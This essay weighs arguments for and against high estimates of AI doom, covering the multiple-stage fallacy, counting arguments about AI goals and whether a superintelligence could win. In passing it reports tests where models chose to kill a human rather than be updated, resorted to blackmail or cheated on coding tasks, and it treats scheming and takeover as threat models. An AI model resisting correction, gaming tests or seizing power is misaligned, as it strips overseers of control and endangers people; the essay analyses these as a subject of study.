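| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 11% | 89% |

Every percentage in the body of this table is a probability of doom. Someone who lists ten steps and calls each 80% likely gets 11% if she assumes that doom requires all ten, or 89% if she assumes that avoiding doom does.

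Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried rewriting his argument in positive terms. In that version, humanity avoids the catastrophe if strategic AI isn't feasible, or if it is feasible but the incentives are weak, and so on, which gives about a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares answers that this is the same argument negated, so survival still needs only one condition to turn out well. To test whether the form of the argument matters, Carlsmith would have to list things that must all go right. Soares gives an example with three: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. A person trying to sound reasonable might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these aren't his own numbers.

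### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had named this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy" years earlier. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of the three errors behind it.

The first error is to estimate the probability of later steps without assuming that the earlier ones happened. Even people who know the rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than seeing it happen would. The second error is to treat every listed step as necessary when the event could come about in another way. Finally, people favour middling probabilities, so multiplying enough steps together can make almost any event look unlikely, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more.

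Yudkowsky's main example is the election forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver put Trump's chances at 2%, as Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reports, but Trump won the nomination. A 50% chance at each of six stages comes to 1 in 64, or 1.6%.

We can see what went wrong by adding a hidden cause. Suppose there was a 15% chance that Trump was a far stronger candidate than he looked. A strong Trump would survive each stage with a probability of 90%, and a weak one with a probability of 43%. His chance at the first stage is then still 50%. But each stage he survives is evidence that he is strong, and by the time he has survived five, the chance that he survives the sixth is 84%. His overall chance is

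0.15 × 0.9⁶ + 0.85 × 0.43⁶ ≈ 8.5%,

about five times what six separate coin tosses would give.

Silver's own diagnosis was a little different. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver blamed himself for turning subjective odds into percentages without a statistical model. The present nomination system dates only from 1972, so he had too few cases to build one. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed that Silver had no real model and had gone beyond the data, which had pointed towards Trump for a long time. (Sam Wang ran the Princeton Election Consortium, which came to grief over the same candidate six months later.)

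*We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the site MetaFilter, quotes Silver as saying that a 2% or 5% chance of Trump winning was too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Six stages at 70% each give about 12%. If he is right, his mistake made the estimate too low by a factor of about six. The same correction would raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to 30%, which is still far below a high estimate.

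### Whether the name is an argument

The multiplication itself is sound. For any four claims,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

This is the chain rule, and it holds however many steps there are and however they depend on one another. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken idea that this equation is false. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have found real mistakes, but that other people use the name without looking for a mistake. To use the objection fairly, a defender of a high estimate has to say which step isn't necessary, or which conditional probability is too low and why.

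Kaufman had reason to be careful about this. He had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky had called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman answers that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in his post said, and that he saw no other likely route to revival. He was not a motivated sceptic either, since he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had been high enough. But he grants that it is hard for anyone to imagine that several surprising things have already happened. He also admits that the first version of his model had so many catch-all entries that it gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons".

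The Bulldog defends his five stages in much the same way, and adds that people make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms replies that calling a number conditional doesn't make it conditional. He objects in particular to the Bulldog's remark that "the outside view" leaves considerable uncertainty at each step. Nobody has a record of cases in which developers built superintelligent agents, ordinary training failed to align them and better methods failed too, so nobody can take an outside view of what would happen next.

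Soares tested this on himself, getting 77% from three premises and then 69% from all six. He takes the drop as a sign that he had committed the fallacy too. But the drop is only eight points, while he and Carlsmith differ by more than seventy. Carlsmith, who tried to keep his numbers consistent, gets about 5% from either version, so the number of steps explains very little of their disagreement. Soares can still argue that Carlsmith's figures would rise if he thought harder about what survival requires, but he has to show which ones and by how much.

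### The mirror error

Disjunctive arguments err in the opposite direction. If someone lists twenty independent ways AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 10% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With a 5% chance for each, the total is 64%, and with 1% it is 18%. Someone who can't distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% risk therefore can't say whether the total should be 64% or 88%.

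People seldom write such calculations down. More often they say that "the case for doom is disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a large number, which makes the error harder to catch than in a list like Carlsmith's.

Harms gives the clearest example, though he is defending the pessimists. He imagines somebody estimating, one year at a time, the chance that humanity survives superintelligence for the next hundred years. She knows nothing in particular about 2093, and 99% feels like a reasonable chance of surviving it. If she gives every year 99%, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so her P(doom) is 63%. At 99.9% a year, it would be about 10%. If she went month by month and 99% still felt reasonable, doom would be practically certain.

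Harms uses this to show that a vague sense of what is reasonable can't supply the probabilities for a long chain of steps. The same objection applies equally to a high estimate based on a long list of things that must go right.

Carlsmith replies to Soares that some arguments are conjunctive and others aren't, and that the skill lies in telling them apart. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is right for a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. When a common cause links the steps, he would make it a step of its own. In Silver's case, that means estimating how likely it was that Trump was a strong campaigner, while allowing some chance that Trump would win even if he wasn't.

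### Whether splitting a forecast makes it better

Research on forecasting does not settle whether to use steps at all. In 2006, Michael Lawrence and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on forecasting by judgment and found surprisingly few studies that compared forecasts made in parts with forecasts made whole. In some of those studies, people extended a series of figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately, and they did better when they judged the effects of several special events one by one. But splitting can make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole or so numerous that the forecaster gets tired.

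None of this closely resembles multiplying six probabilities for an event that has never happened. Kaufman's best evidence comes from business, where companies do much better by estimating how many people will pass each stage between seeing a product and buying it than by guessing the final figure. But those companies can count their customers at every stage, and nobody can do that for superintelligence. Four forecasters could run a more relevant test by forecasting ordinary yes-or-no questions, some in steps and some directly. At 20 minutes per forecast, they could make 70 between them in under six hours, but they would then have to wait to learn the answers.

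The reviews of Carlsmith's argument show that estimating the total directly and multiplying the premises can give different results. The superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their premises, and Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 65%, while his premises multiply to 44%. Part of the superforecasters' gap may come from the arithmetic, since the median of a group's totals needn't equal the product of its medians. Kokotajlo worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and may have raised his total for that reason. A direct estimate can also include routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. Multiplying the premises gave the lower number in both cases, as Yudkowsky would predict, but that doesn't show which number is more accurate.

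### Writing the case both ways

Because the form of the argument influences the estimate so much, the best protection is to write the case twice, once as steps to doom and once as steps to survival. Soares recommends this comparison, which is as useful for checking his estimate as for checking Carlsmith's. For each step, the person making the estimate has to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened and ask what she would have learned from them. The answer can make the next step more or less likely. Byrnes points out that a team that fixed three problems only after each one appeared will probably not prevent the fourth, while a team that prevented all three deserves more trust. She should also list the other ways to reach each outcome, then explain any difference between the two totals.

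Suppose a reader writes out her estimate this way, with no deadline for doom. Her steps are that somebody builds superintelligence (80%), it is misaligned (60%), nobody stops it in time (60%) and it is able to take over (80%). These probabilities multiply to 23%.

She then asks what survival requires if somebody does build it. Researchers have to learn how to align it in time (50%), every developer has to use what they learn (60%), and nobody may use an aligned system to kill or subjugate everyone else (90%). The chance of all three is 27%. She puts the chance that nobody builds it at 20%, so the chance of survival is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.27, or about 42%, and the chance of doom is about 58%.

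She now has two estimates, 23% and 58%. Averaging them would hide her mistakes, which she can find by comparing the lists. In her survival list, she treats every failure as fatal, although she had said that people might stop a misaligned AI and that it might be too weak to take over. In her doom list, she leaves out misuse, and her 60% for misalignment was a guess about one AI system rather than the chance that at least one developer builds a misaligned system. Using the figures in her survival list, that chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%.

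With that correction, the route through misalignment comes to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 27%. Misuse adds 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about two points, if for simplicity she counts it only where every system is aligned. Her total is 29%. To reach 90%, she would have to become much surer that somebody will build superintelligence, and nearly certain that people could neither stop a misaligned one nor survive it.

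## Disputing the inputs

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built by present methods would be misaligned, and that people could neither stop it nor survive it. Their book makes the case largely through parables, so critics have to extract the premises themselves. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lays the argument out more plainly than the book does. It comes to roughly this:

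1. Developers grow AIs instead of designing them. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do.
2. An AI that gets good at hard tasks in this way ends up pursuing goals, and they aren't the goals its makers had in mind.
3. Very few of those goals are best achieved by leaving humanity alive and in charge.
4. Methods for controlling a superintelligence have to work the first time, because afterwards it can resist correction.
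5. A superintelligence with such goals could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

The list omits the premise that someone will build superintelligence, because the book's title is conditional. The argument also doesn't require the AI to be malicious. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe human extinction as a side effect of an AI pursuing something that would look pointless to us. Hardly anyone disputes that developers grow AIs, but critics do dispute the claims about the AI's goals, the lack of a second try, and whether the AI would win.

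Kraus calls the book's thesis unproven, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed, or what will happen before superintelligence arrives. That is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's 99.5%, which Kraus calls premature. But an unproven premise can still be 98% likely. Three premises at 98% each give 94% overall, three at 90% give 73%, and three at 50% give 12.5%. People with any of these estimates can agree that the premises are unproven. To argue someone down from 95%, a critic has to show that a premise is much less probable than that person thinks.

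### Goals nobody chose

An AI trained to paint barns red may come to care about red barns, or it may come to care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, any of which would get the barn painted. Yudkowsky and Soares give this example in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* and support it with an analogy to human evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but most people don't want as many children as possible. They want sex, food and company, which used to lead to children, and they started using contraception when it became available.

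Yudkowsky and Soares once ran an online poll about this. They asked people whether they would pay $1 for a million children around the world to each be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes. Genetically, that is equivalent to about 21,739 children. Nearly half of the more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll seriously, since the respondents were hardly representative.

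The usual objection is that training an AI differs from evolution in ways that matter. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds very little of what the brain eventually learns. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think this kind of training is more like a person's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral, for example, will very probably think so too. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Bentham's Bulldog adds that developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead and train an AI for situations it hasn't met yet.

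Harms grants that AI, unlike evolution, has an intelligent designer who can check, anticipate and adapt. He considers this an important difference but doubts that it will be enough. Evolution failed because it couldn't give our ancestors practice with condoms, and developers likewise can't give an AI practice with technologies nobody has invented. He imagines a human mind that is copied into a computer and then edits itself until it wants only to do accounting. Almost nothing in an AI's training prepares it to treat such a being well.

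These differences make the evolution analogy much weaker evidence for the goals premise, but they don't show that training will produce the right goals. A critic who stops here has shown only that the premise is unproven.

### What counting goals can establish

People often use a counting argument to defend the premise that most goals are deadly. They argue that a superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and hardly any of them leave room for us, so it will probably have one that doesn't. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* applies similar reasoning to plans. It argues that if we picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some enormous technical feat, such as running a human brain on a computer, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because most such plans involve gathering resources and removing threats. Most of the disagreement is about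 the essay's further claim that present methods will produce AIs whose plans are more like these random ones than like those of brilliant humans.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). In an experiment they cite, a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers to other sums. Judging by that count, we should expect the network to fail on sums it hasn't seen, but such networks do learn to add. Other researchers showed that bad networks exist by deliberately training some that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, but ordinary training avoids them.

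Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible goals is no guide to which goals training selects, and that the chance of AIs spontaneously scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to seize power later, is perhaps 0.1% or less. They argue far better for the first conclusion than for the second. Refuting an argument for scheming only returns us to the prior, and lowering that to 0.1% requires evidence that scheming is improbable. They offer a little, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly. That seems much too weak to support odds of 999 to 1. Even a well-supported 0.1% wouldn't be a P(doom), because an AI could have deadly goals without scheming.

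Defenders of counting have since repaired the argument by counting the possible settings of a network's numbers instead of the possible functions. Commenters on the essay point out that a simple function corresponds to far more settings than a complicated one, so this count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. Applied to goals, the repaired argument favours simple ones, and the simplest goal that fits the training may not be the one the makers wanted. But the argument now depends mostly on simplicity, rather than on how many goals are possible. As one commenter notes, if a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible guess at its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 60%.

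*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that counting gives us some reason to worry, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train AIs. Most DNA sequences that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, yet clever animals usually have legs because evolution selected for them. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up training that selects as reliably for not killing us. One commenter believes a random superintelligence would almost certainly be unfriendly, but still estimates about a 50% chance of a friendly one after allowing for how developers train it. He says he made the numbers up, but they show that someone can accept the counting argument completely and still put P(doom) far below 95%.

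A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a small experiment by Langosco and colleagues that bears more directly on goals. They trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, as the barn example predicts. But when the coin's position varied in a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin, although countless stranger goals would have fitted those games equally well. Pessimists can reply that this remedy was available only because the researchers knew that running right might not lead to the coin.

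### Alignment by default

The Bulldog thinks there is a 70% chance that methods roughly like today's would produce a superintelligence that doesn't kill or disempower everyone. He has in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which workers compare an AI's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers the workers prefer and then adjust the AI until it scores well with that model. He thinks this tends to produce a creature we like, much as rewards and shocks shape a rat's behaviour. He also argues that if training tended to produce AIs that aim to take over, takeover would already come up in the reasoning today's models write out before answering, and that it doesn't. He thinks takeover requires an unlimited goal, which most people don't have, and he sees no obvious reason training would give an AI one.

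Harms has a reply to each argument:

- **RLHF.** It rewards what the workers like, which isn't always good. If slaveholders had used it, their AI would have learned to defend slavery.
- **Written reasoning.** Thoughts of takeover don't help an AI with its training tasks, so training wouldn't encourage them. He expects the early signs to be small and well-meaning, such as an AI deciding that it should reach more people so that it can help them.
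- **Unlimited goals.** An AI that runs out of time or computing power fails at almost any task. If its training generalises as well as the Bulldog hopes, it may also learn to want resources and safety in general.

Harms also disputes that today's AIs are aligned, and thinks they look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do much harm. In conversation, the Bulldog conceded that "not very agentic" described earlier AIs better than "nice". When a reader told Harms that the Bulldog had probably meant present alignment methods in general rather than RLHF alone, Harms admitted that much of his criticism might then fail.

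Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AIs usually behave well. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that a friendly AI and one with strange goals would both be helpful in ordinary conditions, so we can tell them apart only in unusual ones. Their list of bad-looking cases includes an Anthropic test in which nine out of ten models were willing to kill a human rather than be updated. Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is recognisably human behaviour, and rare. That is a good objection to calling the goals alien, but the argument for doom requires only that they be unintended. As one commenter points out, a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

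Barnett and colleagues also compare suspecting hidden motives to worrying that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned. Many motives are compatible with baking cookies, but nobody suspects murder without specific evidence. But we trust the cookies because people have shared food countless times and very rarely poisoned it. We have no such record for superintelligence, so the lack of specific evidence doesn't make hidden motives improbable.

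Harms's replies show that the Bulldog's reasons for giving alignment by default a 70% chance are weaker than he thought, but not that the chance is only 5%. A neutral reader could learn more from harder versions of the coin experiment, run on increasingly capable AIs. Researchers would train an AI towards one goal, then put it in unfamiliar situations where that goal and similar ones lead to different actions. If wrong goals became rarer as AIs became more capable, the reader should move towards the Bulldog's view, and if they became more common, towards Soares's. The AIs would have to not realise they were being tested, which gets harder to arrange as they get smarter.

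### Whether there is a second try

Cars and aeroplanes became safer because engineers could learn from crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers won't be able to learn this way with superintelligence. In their view, an AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals, but after some point it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but need them to work after it.

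Critics ask why the change should be so sudden. Barnett and colleagues point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend a long time in the same position while people find and fix their faults. Clara Collier, who also reviewed the book, writes in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's usual abbreviation) that the book's scenario needs a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, complains in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the book hardly discusses the period before superintelligence. He expects that by then researchers will have much stronger AIs than today's and will be used to seeing them misbehave with noticeably bad results.

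The premise combines two claims. One is that nobody can safely test the first AI able to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares are right to insist on this, and it is true however slowly AI improves. The other is that methods which worked on the AIs just before it will fail on that AI, and how likely this is depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose methods that work on one generation have a 95% chance of working on the next, and developers can repair every failure they survive. If the last step is a single generation, the chance of disaster at that step is 5%, but if AI jumps ten generations at once, it is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

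Gradual progress helps only if the repairs remove faults. Harms worries that further training will instead teach an AI to hide them, in which case the successes before the last step would mean little. A reader could judge this by checking how often safety methods that passed every test on one generation of AI fail on the next, and whether those failures cluster after big jumps in ability.

### Near-misses and shutdown

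Even if alignment fails, an early scare may prompt people to act in time. The Bulldog expects a misaligned AI's predecessors to do something dramatic before they are strong enough to win, such as making a failed bid for power or killing many people. He gives a 60% chance that people would then shut the technology down. He cites Chernobyl as a precedent because governments turned against nuclear power after it, even though the risks of nuclear power were low.

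Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clumsy enough to be caught will be much less capable than the one that matters, so people may draw the wrong lesson from it. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, governments might restrict private developers while the leading laboratories carried on. Harms expects governments to shut down civilian research but spend heavily on their own projects and race each other. He also points out that after Chernobyl, Italy shut down its reactors but France kept building them. One country that carried on as France did would be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

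Harms then lists five things that have to go right: the AI does something frightening, people notice, they unite against it, they win, and they keep the technology banned. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%. He borrows this arithmetic from the Bulldog's remark about five stages, but it has the same fault he finds in the Bulldog's calculation, which is that it treats linked steps as independent. An AI that kills thousands of people is hard to miss, and countries that unite against it are more likely to keep a ban. So 33% is probably too low if 80% is right for each step.

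Kraus doubts that the public will ignore the danger from AI. In the book's story, an AI called Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody ever suspects an AI. He finds this hard to believe of a world that has already lived through AI job losses, scams and weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Kraus says it would take another book to assess that claim.

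Harms would count the Bulldog's 60% towards the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, and that chance doesn't affect the book's conditional claim. The most useful evidence would be how governments respond to a disaster that an AI causes against its makers' wishes. A neutral reader should move towards the Bulldog's view if governments stop companies from training more capable systems, rival countries join in, and the ban outlasts the news coverage. New rules on how people may use existing systems would be much weaker evidence.

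### Whether a superintelligence could win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They expect a superintelligence to think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons we haven't thought of. Their "wild guess" is that it could work out how to design new forms of life in less than a week.

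Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls this the weakest part of the case. It accepts that nobody will be able to reliably align AI, because AIs are too complex to predict however clever one is. But it argues that living things, wars and elections are also too complex to predict, so a superintelligence would have to run real experiments, which are slow. The superintelligence would also start with far fewer resources than governments have. Brilliant physicists helped to win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge. And people could ask other AIs for help, so the best AI would have to outwit humans advised by the second-best.

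Some of this is persuasive, especially against the guess of a week. But a superintelligence doesn't need perfect predictions. Human engineers manage without them by testing and allowing generous margins for error. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to do the same, and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Harms adds that if nobody has shut the AI down by this stage, it can experiment in the open, with money, staff and human friends. It may not need a war if people come to depend on it and gradually hand everything over.

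The objection's suggestion that we ask the second-best AI for help depends on the goals premise. If the same training gives every AI unintended goals, the second-best AI may not be on our side either. Kraus thinks that even imperfect alignment might be enough to stop the AIs colluding. So someone who is confident that all advanced AIs will be misaligned can reasonably be more confident that the AIs would win.

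The Bulldog gives an 80% chance that a misaligned superintelligence could kill or disempower everyone. He raised it from 70% after learning that an AI might be able to run on an ordinary PC, which would make it much harder to switch off. This one fact changed one input, and raised his total only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Research that depends on slow experiments is another way to test this input. If AIs start designing drugs or organisms that work on the first attempt, the objection that experiments would slow them down becomes much weaker. If they still need years of trials, as human researchers do, and the leading AI is never more than a few months ahead of its rivals, there is reason to doubt that it could win quickly.

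### Which inputs move the total

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and recalculates the total, which shows which disagreements matter most to the result. The Bulldog's five inputs, stated as the chance that each stage goes wrong, give a total of 2.6%. The table raises each input to 95%, first one at a time and then all together.

| Input raised to 95% | Bulldog's figure | New total |
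|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence | 90% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary training fails to align it | 30% | 8% |
| Later alignment work fails too | 30% | 8% |
| Nobody shuts it down in time | 40% | 6% |
| It can defeat humanity | 80% | 3% |
| Both alignment inputs | 30% and 30% | 26% |
| Both alignment inputs and shutdown | 30%, 30% and 40% | 62% |
| All five | as above | 77% |

No single correction raises the Bulldog's total above 9%, even one that makes a stage certain to go wrong. Harms is most sarcastic about near-misses, but replacing the Bulldog's 60% chance of a shutdown with Harms's 33% only raises the total to 4.4%. The two alignment inputs matter most, and Harms has a good argument that they are really one, because several of the methods the Bulldog counts on later, such as directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, must already have failed if ordinary training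 didn't work. Together, the two inputs imply a 91% chance that alignment succeeds. If the Bulldog had estimated that chance directly at 50%, his total would be 14%.

Suppose someone puts doom at 95% if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods. She is 98% sure that it will have deadly goals despite all alignment work, 98% sure that nobody will stop it in time, and 99% sure that it can win. Lowering any one of these to about 51% would bring her P(doom) below 50%, so a critic can't tell from the arithmetic alone which one to dispute.

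The goals premise is the best target because the others depend on it. If she came to think training often produces the intended goals, she would also have to expect more help from friendly AIs in catching and fighting a bad one. Lowering the goals premise to 70% might then lower the chance that nobody stops a bad AI to 85%, and the chance that it wins to 80%. Her total would be 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 48%. Lowering only the chance that it wins to 70% would leave her at 67%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why so much of the debate is about what training does.

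Another input is time. MIRI's essay says its author would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AI able to do science at a human level was 200 years away. His pessimism about alignment therefore depends partly on a forecast that researchers won't have long enough to work on it, and someone could dispute that forecast without knowing anything about neural networks.

*The statement IABIED is true even if the book IABIED is...* makes a bolder claim, that the book's title would hold even if more than 95% of its specific arguments were wrong, because humanity has to solve many separate problems at once. Suppose a 95% chance of doom comes from twenty independent problems, each equally likely to be fatal. Each then has about a 14% chance of killing everyone, so if nineteen turn out not to be problems, the chance of doom falls to 14%. The title can hold without nearly all of its supporting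 arguments only if some of the remaining problems would almost certainly be fatal by themselves, and the case for those has to be good.

### Choosing a prior

When the main argument for a premise fails, how far a person's confidence in the premise falls depends on how confident she was before she heard the argument. Suppose she is 98% sure of the goals premise because of the counting argument, and Belrose and Pope convince her that the argument is worthless. If she was at 50% before she heard it, she goes back to 50%, and her total falls to about 49%. If she was already at 80%, her total falls only to about 78%. So showing that a premise is unproven can defeat a high estimate, but only if the person's prior was low or middling.

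MIRI's essay defends a pessimistic prior. Complex software nearly always goes wrong in ways its makers didn't expect, and software that has to withstand attack goes wrong even more often. The problem is worse when the software is new, nobody understands how it works and rival teams are racing to finish. This is a good base rate for whether the first superintelligence will have serious faults. But most software faults are a nuisance until somebody fixes them, so the record doesn't support the idea that a fault would be fatal. To show that, one still has to argue that there would be no second try and that the AI would win.

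There are a few rough precedents for creating an agent more capable than its creator. Parents often raise children who become more capable than they are, and can't choose what those children will want, but the children seldom kill them. Founders create companies that become far more powerful than any person and drift from their original purposes, and none of these has wiped out humanity. These precedents may not apply to AI, because children inherit human nature and companies consist of people. MIRI's essay argues that human decency depends on complicated machinery in the brain, which an AI wouldn't get just by being raised like a child. Barnett and colleagues think upbringing is a good model for AI training. Anyone who uses children as the base rate has therefore already taken a side on the goals premise.

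Pessimists also assume that the AI will be hostile, or at least indifferent, when they cite their favourite precedents. The Europeans who defeated the Aztecs, for example, had better technology, including guns, but they had come to conquer.

No base rate fits the whole question, but precedents are more useful for single premises. Software is a precedent for whether there will be faults, other technologies for whether people can fix faults as they go, and wars between unequal sides for whether the stronger side wins. A critic who thinks Soares's priors are too high can therefore dispute them one premise at a time.

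Evidence that went into a prior can't also be used to update it. MIRI's essay gives the obscurity of the code and the race between developers as reasons to start out pessimistic, and it lists the opacity of present AI systems as a separate reason to expect ruin. Someone who started at 80% because nobody understands these systems can't raise her estimate again for the same reason.

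## Disputing the update

A critic can accept someone's prior and every fact she cites but still dispute her update, the step from prior to posterior. He can object that she counted one fact twice, gave a fact too much weight, heard mostly from one side, or let evidence move her in only one direction. People with very low estimates make the same mistakes.

### Counting one consideration several times

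Suppose someone starts with a P(doom) of 20% and then learns three things, each five times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. If the three are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 125, and she should move to 97%. If all three restate the same evidence, the combined ratio is only 5, and she should move only to 56%.

Most real cases fall in between. For two pieces of evidence, E and F, the rule is

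combined ratio = (ratio for E) × (ratio for F among people who already know E).

To get the second factor, she has to ask how surprising F would be to someone who already knew E, both in a world headed for doom and in a safe one. If the factors for her three items are 5, 2 and 1.5, they multiply to 15, and she ends at 79%.

Yudkowsky and Soares's barn-painting AI, their comparison with evolution, and the count of possible goals all support the premise that training won't give an AI the goals its makers want. They also all assume that many different goals would lead to equally good performance and that training doesn't reliably pick the right one. She can test how far the three overlap by supposing that this assumption is false. If all three then fail, together they are only about as reliable as the assumption. Even if they were entirely separate, they could make her certain only of that premise.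 She would still need other reasons to think that people could neither stop a misaligned AI nor survive it.

Sceptics can double count too. A commenter on Hanania's site reads him as saying that the arguments against doom are largely independent, and that doom is possible only if all of them are wrong. With four independent arguments, each as likely to be right as wrong, doom is at most about 6% likely. But if all four assume that intelligence doesn't bring much power, they all fail if that assumption is wrong, and the limit could be as high as 50%.

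### Evidence that is just as likely in a safe world

A fact that fits a prediction of doom is almost no evidence for it if the fact fits a safe future about as well. The race between AI companies is alarming, for example, but companies race to sell most new technologies, so we would probably see a race even if alignment were going to turn out fine.

Suppose a fact has a 95% chance of being true if doom is coming. If it has a 10% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 9.5, and learning the fact should raise someone's P(doom) from 20% to about 70%. If it has an 80% chance otherwise, the ratio is about 1.2, and her P(doom) should rise only to about 23%. People who ask only how well the evidence fits their view ignore how likely that evidence would be if they were wrong.

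This matters a lot for laboratory tests in which AIs behave badly. The LessWrong post *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment in Claude* argues that many of the most alarming results need "dirty or dissonant setups", with oddly corrupted goals or incentives. One example is a well-known insider-trading test run by Apollo Research, a group that checks AI models for deception. The post suggests the AI may have inferred that it was really supposed to make the illegal trade and cover it up. If so, an AI that only wanted to please its users might have behaved the same way, and the result would provide little evidence about hidden goals.

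Researchers can check this by removing the hint and rerunning the test. If the bad behaviour disappears, it was probably about as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. If it persists through many changes to the setup, the ratio should be higher.

### Choosing the rival explanation

People can also inflate a likelihood ratio by comparing doom with an alternative that hardly anyone believes. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by recent AIs, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks, flattery, and conversations that drove users to delusion. They say the list looks just as one would expect if AIs had "alien drives", and not as one would expect if it were easy to make AIs nice.

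The second half of that is right, but Barnett and colleagues see only human faults on the list and offer "human drives" as a different rival explanation. An AI that learned from human writing could pick up human vices as well as manners, so flattery and cheating needn't show that it wants anything alien.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that training gives AIs deadly goals, a 70% chance that it gives them faults people can fix, and a 10% chance that making AIs nice is easy. She thinks a list like this one had a 90% chance of appearing in the deadly case, 60% in the fixable case and 5% in the easy case. If she compares only deadly with easy, the ratio is 18, and her 20% becomes 82%. But to do the sum properly she has to average over both of the safe cases:

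(0.70 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.05) / 0.80 ≈ 0.53.

The ratio is then 0.90/0.53, or 1.7, and she ends at 30%. The list nearly rules out the easy case, but the fixable case is still by far the most likely, at 69%.

Critics do the same thing when they refute a pessimist who expected everything to go wrong right away. Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, checks the argument for doom against events from 2023 to 2025 and finds no sustained self-improvement by AI, no autonomous strategic awareness and no "intractable lethal misalignment". That would be strong evidence against someone who had expected all of this by 2025. But by his own account, the writers he criticises predict disaster within the next decade, so they would not have expected to see much of this yet either.

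A fair comparison describes each side's view in words its supporters would accept. Describing optimists as thinking AIs never misbehave, or pessimists as thinking today's chatbots are already trying to kill us, would be unfair because few people on either side hold those views.

### Arguments somebody went looking for

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why estimates such as 80% by 2070 made him uneasy. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for doom, and that no community had spent the same effort looking for arguments against it. A newcomer who weighs the published arguments will therefore overestimate the case for doom.

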